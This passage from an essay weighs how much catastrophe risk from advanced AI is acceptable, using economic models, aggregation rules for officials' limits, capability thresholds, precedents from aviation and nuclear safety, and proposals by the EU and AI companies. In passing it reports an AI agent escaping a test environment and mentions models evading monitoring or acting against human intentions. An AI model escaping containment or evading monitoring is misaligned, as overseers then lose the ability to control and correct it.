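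A simplified case shows why curvature matters so much. Suppose the AI would immediately make everyone ten times as rich, while refusing it would leave incomes unchanged. With today's consumption set at 1 and *γ* at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and would rise to 6.9 with the AI. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 0.9/6.9, or 13%.

| Curvature (*γ*) | Utility today | Utility when ten times as rich | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk when 100 times as rich |
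|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 28% | 43% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

At a curvature of 2, utility can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The first tenfold increase in consumption provides nine-tenths of the possible gain, so there is hardly any reason to accept more risk for a second. At a curvature of 1, every tenfold increase adds 2.3 to utility.

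The full model allows for growth of 2% a year without AI, which lowers the limits because people would become richer anyway. It also includes a death rate of 1% a year and some discounting of the future. The AI either raises growth to 10% a year or provides unlimited consumption at once, and it may also halve the death rate.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
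|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, the value of life adds up to 325 without the AI and 342 with 10% growth, which gives a limit of 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the total rises to 458 and the limit to 29%. Longer lives raise the limit so much because an added year brings the full utility of being alive, which doesn't shrink as people get richer.

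At a curvature of exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. But the table doesn't show which value is right, and the choice between 1.01 and 2 changes the limit for faster growth by a factor of seven.

In a simpler version of the model, the government chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. A life-year is initially worth six times consumption, so a 1% risk means an expected loss of 6% of consumption in the first year, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, so the government shouldn't start. At a 1% risk it should stop when people are rich enough for a life-year to be worth ten times consumption. That takes 40 years with a curvature of 1, for a total extinction risk of one in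 three, and 4.5 years with a curvature of 2, for a total risk of 4%. This version assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Adding ordinary growth, as Houlden (2024) does in *'The AI Dilemma'*, weakens the case for running large risks.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. In the tenfold example with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would break even at a 26% risk instead of 13%. Officials are usually better off than most of the people their decisions affect, so a limit based on an official's own income may be stricter than many of those people would choose. It may also be too lax for the rich, who have less to gain.

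### When longer life is the main benefit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's figures are much higher because nearly all the benefit comes from longer life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. The model counts only people alive today and values every year of life equally. Launching the AI then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

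The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If successful AI added only the 20 years offered in the Australian survey, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted future years by 3% annually, the 97% would fall to about 44%, since most of the 1,400 years are far in the future.

The 97% also assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

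(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the government should launch once the risk reaches 19%. If research halves the risk every year, it should wait until the risk is 3.4%. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a government facing an initial risk of 50% should wait 9.4 years in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

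The same values can produce a risk limit of 97%, 19% or 3.4%, depending on what waiting would achieve. This is a strong reason to tell officials how quickly the risk could fall, and to let them choose a delay. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also weighs the risk of launching against the dangers of waiting. It finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more risk.

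In a footnote, Bostrom extends the model behind the 97% figure to partial catastrophes by using the expected share of people killed. By that measure, a system certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would be slightly better than no system, because it would give people an average of 42 years (3% of 1,400). Most people would surely reject such a system, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to the risks they would accept.

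In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who earlier objected to companies gambling with everyone's lives, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations. He also notes that people's interests differ, since the old, sick and poor have more reason to want an early launch. This fits the finding that sicker patients often accept riskier treatments.

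### Paying to make AI safer

Models can also estimate willingness to pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway and estimates how much it is worth spending to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. The main calculation assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% extinction risk, and that a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of national output each year for ten years.

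Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the optimal level of spending averaged 8.1%. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The case for large spending therefore depends on whether safety research works, which can't be inferred from the value of a life.

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case for prevention, using ordinary government cost-benefit analysis. They consider a ten-year programme of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years makes the programme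 worth $646 billion to the United States.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of this argument because it is a judgement, not a measurement. But the programme's benefits would still cover its cost at about 0.06 points, and the calculation gives no value to foreign lives. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so a government could support the programme without caring about the distant future.

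Valuing present lives can justify both accepting a large AI risk and spending heavily to reduce it. An official could accept a 4.9% risk if the only alternative were to give up AI for good, and still pay to bring the risk down to 1%. Jones notes that limits on acceptable risk apply once the AI can no longer be made safer.

### People who don't exist yet

For people who think the worst part of extinction is the loss of future generations, *L* is very large, so the break-even probability for a gain that benefits only the present generation is close to zero. If future people share in the gain, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk. In Jones's model, it lowers the limit for unlimited consumption at a curvature of 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from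 longer lives.

The 91% figure assumes that the choice is now or never. If refusing AI today only delays it by 50 years, most future generations will get the longer lives anyway, and launching now risks their existence for the sake of people who would die during the delay. An official who cares about future people should therefore set a high limit only if she thinks this is humanity's last chance to build such an AI.

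Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government couldn't base its policy on the overwhelming importance of future people, because most voters would reject the sacrifices this would require. They propose that the government instead count what citizens are willing to pay for future generations. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges that help survivors rebuild civilisation. This seems a sensible rule for public spending, but it is less convincing as a rule for imposing a risk of extinction, since future people can't vote or pay to prevent it.

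### Comparing a stated limit with an implied one

An interviewer can use these models to check an official's answer. Suppose an official says he would accept at most a 0.1% risk of extinction for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year. When the interviewer asks about the values and beliefs behind that limit, he says he would accept up to a 7.6% risk of death to become ten times as rich, which corresponds to a curvature of 3. He doesn't expect AI to lengthen lives, and he accepts the model's discounting of the future. From these answers, the model calculates a limit of 1.9%, 19 times the one he stated.

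The official might decide that his 0.1% limit was too strict. He might instead realise that he doesn't believe in decades of 10% growth, since in the simplified model a 0.1% limit is consistent with a permanent rise in consumption of only about 0.6%. Or he might say that extinction is about 19 times as bad as the model assumes, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Any of these changes would make his answers consistent. If he objects to imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it, the interviewer should record that separately, because the model doesn't account for consent.

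The same method works for officials whose limits are very high. Suppose a second official accepts a 90% risk because she expects AI to provide 1,400 years of life. The interviewer could ask what risk of immediate death she would take to double her remaining years. If she values every year equally, she should accept up to 50%. If she answers 10%, extra years must lose value quickly for her, and applying the same curvature to 1,400 years gives a limit of about 42%. She could then lower her 90% limit or raise her 10% answer.

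It is better to show officials a range than a single figure. If the first official isn't sure whether his curvature is 2 or 3, his limit in the model could be anywhere from 1.9% to 4.9%, and if he also thinks AI might halve the death rate, the range extends to 29%. He could then see that his limit depends far more on his expectations about medicine than on his exact attitude to wealth.

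## Turning stated tolerances into limits on AI systems

Suppose five officials have each worked out a consistent limit on the risk they would accept in return for the same benefit. The risk is that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people over ten years. Their limits are 0.001%, 0.02%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A government needs a single limit, and its value depends on how the government combines these five.

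| Rule | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| All five officials must accept the risk | 0.001% |
| Four of the five must accept it | 0.02% |
| Three of the five must accept it (the median) | 0.1% |
| The risk is allowed unless four of the five reject it | 1% |
| Average of the five answers | 1.2% |

The strictest rule sets the limit at the lowest tolerance any official states, so one sincere answer of zero would rule out any system with a known risk. Adding more officials can lower this limit but never raise it. Averaging the answers has the opposite weakness, because a single very high answer can raise the limit a lot.

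Two of the rules require four of the five to agree, but one produces a limit 50 times the other because the rules differ in what happens without agreement. Requiring broad agreement to *proceed* seems wiser when the risk is a catastrophe, since a government can usually reverse a refusal. A refusal that lets a rival gain a permanent advantage would be an exception.

### Dividing the total

Suppose the government chooses the median, 0.1% over ten years, and expects five developers to release two systems a year each. That makes 100 releases. If *R* is the total limit, *D* the number of developers, *S* the number of systems each releases in a year and *Y* the number of years, an equal share for each release is

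*r* = *R* / (*D* × *S* × *Y*),

or 0.001%, which is 1 in 100,000. The shares keep the total within the limit even if the risks are linked, since the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the government instead allowed 0.1% for every release, and the risks were independent, the ten-year total could reach 9.5%.

Limits can also cover each route to harm separately or all routes together. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same but let a launch company accept more risk from one danger if the risk from the others was lower.

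Equal shares are simple, but a company could split in two to get a second share, and a newcomer would need a share after the others had used up the limit. The government could let companies buy and sell shares, but the richest company might then buy the right to impose most of the risk. The government also can't allocate shares to systems built abroad. If the limit is 0.1% and foreign systems already carry a 0.06% risk, it must either leave only 0.04% for its own developers or apply the limit only to the risk those developers add.

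Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the *added* risk where a danger, such as cyberattacks, already exists without AI, but they say it is unclear whether the baseline for measuring it should include competitors' systems. If the baseline includes systems that competitors are expected to build, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The period that a limit covers also matters. A one-year limit fits a company's planning cycle, but a terrorist group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and the resulting deaths would fall outside the period. For a model that anyone can download, the limit should cover harm for as long as people can use the model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

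### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Evaluators can test what a system can do, but no test can directly measure a 0.001% risk of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The developer traces how the system could lead to the harm, then works out how capable it would have to be for the risk to exceed the risk threshold.

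Suppose the whole 0.001% is allotted to the risk from help with biological weapons, and that 20 groups would try to use the system to start a pandemic. If the system could guide novices through every laboratory step, it would raise each group's chance of killing more than 10 million people by 1 in a million. The added risk would then be about 20 in a million, or 0.002%, which is twice the limit. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten attempts would cut it to 0.0002%.

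The company could turn this into a rule that if novices using the system can complete every step in a supervised test, it must not release the system without safeguards that stop at least nine in ten attempts. Evaluators could check both conditions without estimating the chance of a pandemic. But the rule still depends on the guess that there are 20 groups, and it would allow ten times the risk if there were 200.

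A risk threshold gives a company a common unit for comparing different risks. Without one, the company may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished product to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Risk thresholds also take likelihood into account. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have tended to ask whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm while neglecting how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds stricter than necessary.

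Koessler and colleagues don't want risk thresholds to settle decisions alone, because risk estimates are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well how AI systems fail. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. For now, exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to inform its board or regulator, or to run further tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that a risk estimate suggests is too lax, if the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. That exception is generous, since a company that wants to release a product can usually find such reasons.

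### When the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred

Suppose a developer estimates the risk from a release at 0.0005%, half the limit, but the true risk could be a hundred times higher or lower. The true risk could then be as high as 0.05%, which is 50 times the limit.

The possible errors don't cancel out. If there is a 50% chance that the estimate is right, a 25% chance that the risk is a hundred times higher and a 25% chance that it is a hundred times lower, the average risk is

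0.5 × 0.0005% + 0.25 × 0.05% + 0.25 × 0.000005% ≈ 0.013%.

This average is about 13 times the limit. An official who wants to limit expected deaths should use it, so the release fails even though the developer's best estimate is within the limit.

To be sure of meeting the limit, the developer would need an estimate a hundred times below it, or 1 in 10 million. An estimate above 1 in 1,000 would fail even if it were a hundred times too high. The evidence can't show whether a system meets the limit if the estimate falls in the ten-thousandfold range between those figures, as many honest estimates probably would. In that range, the developer may release the system if the regulator has the burden of proving it too dangerous, but must wait if the developer has the burden of proving it safe enough.

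### Experts' estimates beside an official's limit

The estimates in the 2026 study of 272 experts seem high enough to avoid this problem. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. On average, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming no further safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, their estimates for all 24 areas were still above 5%. According to MIT's website for the study, a 10% risk over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks.

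However, the study defined catastrophe broadly to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale loss such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. At the American value of a statistical life used earlier ($11.8 million), $100 billion in damage is equivalent to about 8,500 deaths.

The difference could reverse an official's decision. For the official who would accept a 0.1% risk of 10 million deaths, the break-even formula puts the benefit at about 10,000 deaths. If he values every death equally, he should accept up to about a 1% risk of a million deaths, so a 10% risk is ten times too high. But he should accept up to about a 54% risk of losing $100 billion, which is well above 10%. The experts' 10% therefore can't be compared with his tolerance until someone separates the two harms.

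The 24 areas also overlap, which makes it hard to know the total risk. If 18 areas each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but if all 18 figures described the same event, it would be 10%. A government with one limit for AI as a whole would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries have published numerical limits for decades, but few of them came from asking people what they would accept. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

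European guidance on certifying large aircraft derives the same number from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all such failures together. The guidance then assumes, arbitrarily by its own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each gets a limit of 1 in a billion. No survey of passengers was part of this derivation.

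Britain's nuclear regulators use two limits. They regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In 1992, when British regulators considered acceptable levels of risk, they reviewed the risks people run in everyday activities such as driving. This approach is close to Starr's method and has the same weakness.

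American regulators came closer to asking people. When they set safety goals in 1983, they compared nuclear power with coal and consulted the public. But a consultation gathers comments from people who choose to respond, rather than asking a representative sample for the highest risk they would accept. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. If 100 reactors were exactly at the first limit, one core would be damaged per century on average.

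Many regulators seem to have borrowed their numbers from one another. Shipping regulators, for example, took their ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

Copying a limit on individual risk would also fail to account for how many people could die at once. If AI had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at Britain's "broadly acceptable" level, even though the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year and humanity could end. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, but these limits vary widely. In a survey of industries and countries cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing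 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### What the EU and AI companies require

In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies commonly set the limit on acceptable risk, and companies must show that they stay within it. AI developers mostly choose their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or estimates of risk.

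The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, is more specific. It is voluntary, but the European Commission says companies can rely on it to meet their obligations under the AI Act. A company that signs must divide each large-scale risk into measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

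The company must estimate a risk's probability and severity, but it may answer in words such as "unlikely" and "high". It doesn't have to state what probability of catastrophe it would accept, though it may include risk estimates in its tiers. Before putting a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. The AI Office can therefore examine the company's reasoning, but that reasoning may not include a number to compare with a survey of officials or the public.

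Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later signed the Code, but the safety frameworks they published in 2025 still relied on capability thresholds and gave no maximum probability of catastrophe. xAI published some numerical limits that year, such as that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limit applies to a model's behavior in a test, which is only one input to the risk of a catastrophe.

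Companies do act on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reports early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and describes stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing advanced training, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument like those British nuclear operators must submit. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

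### Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, proposes that all leading developers share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. They say that OpenAI's own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

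They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, developers calculate its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that always gave it 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4.

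Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't state where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It suggests only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, called the proposal a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was more favourable and thought perplexity was a good candidate for tracking progress.

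Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

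The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. If companies could make progress only through reinforcement learning, they would do more of it, and Kaplan thinks this may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

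This would be a better set of measurements, but neither proposal limits risk itself. Two models with identical scores could pose very different risks if one company guarded its model well and the other let thieves copy it. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but any attempt to build it carries some chance of losing control, and they don't say how large a chance they would accept. Someone would still have to estimate how risk changes with the perplexity score to turn an official's tolerance of 0.1% into a limit on that score.

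### Objections to a published limit

A fixed limit gives companies a reason to lower their risk estimates. If the limit is 0.001%, a developer whose honest estimate is 0.003% has to delay its product, but it could avoid the delay by adjusting some of the many guesses in the calculation. Experts in the 2025 survey on thresholds had the same worry. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and estimating each step towards a harm separately. For example, one assessor might judge how likely terrorists are to obtain a pathogen, and another how likely they are to release it. This helps only if the assessors are independent. If the company can persuade five assessors to halve their figures, the combined estimate falls to a thirty-second of what it would have been.

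Capability thresholds don't remove the temptation, because a company can also test its model half-heartedly and miss what the model can do. Whichever kind of limit a regulator uses, it probably needs access to the model to make some estimates of its own.

Publishing a number may also legitimise the risk. If a government announces that a 0.001% risk per release is acceptable, a developer may treat any lower risk as permitted and stop improving its safeguards. The usual reply is that governments and companies already accept some risk whenever they allow a release, and a published figure at least lets people object to it. If the catastrophe in question would kill 10 million people, critics can point out that a 0.001% risk means 100 expected deaths and ask why that is acceptable for one product.

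Britain's middle zone offers a more practical answer, because operators in it must keep reducing risk even after they get under the upper limit. Suppose a release has a 0.0008% risk of killing 10 million people, which amounts to 80 expected deaths, and another safeguard would halve that risk. The safeguard would avoid 40 expected deaths, worth $472 million at $11.8 million each. Under the British approach, the developer would have to add it even if it cost somewhat more than that.

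The people who set the limit may also gain from a lax one. This conflict of interest is the most serious objection to current practice, in which developers judge how much risk from their own products is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit, but a government that wants to beat a rival country also benefits from a lax limit, and most of the people it puts at risk may live elsewhere.

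Excluding officials with an interest in the decision can change the limit considerably. If the officials who would accept 1% and 5% work for a ministry that promotes the AI industry, leaving them out lowers the median from 0.1% to 0.02%. But those two may understand the benefits best, and the others could have interests too, such as avoiding blame. The government could publish the limit with and without them, put the same question to a citizens' panel, and require any minister who chooses the higher limit to explain why in public.
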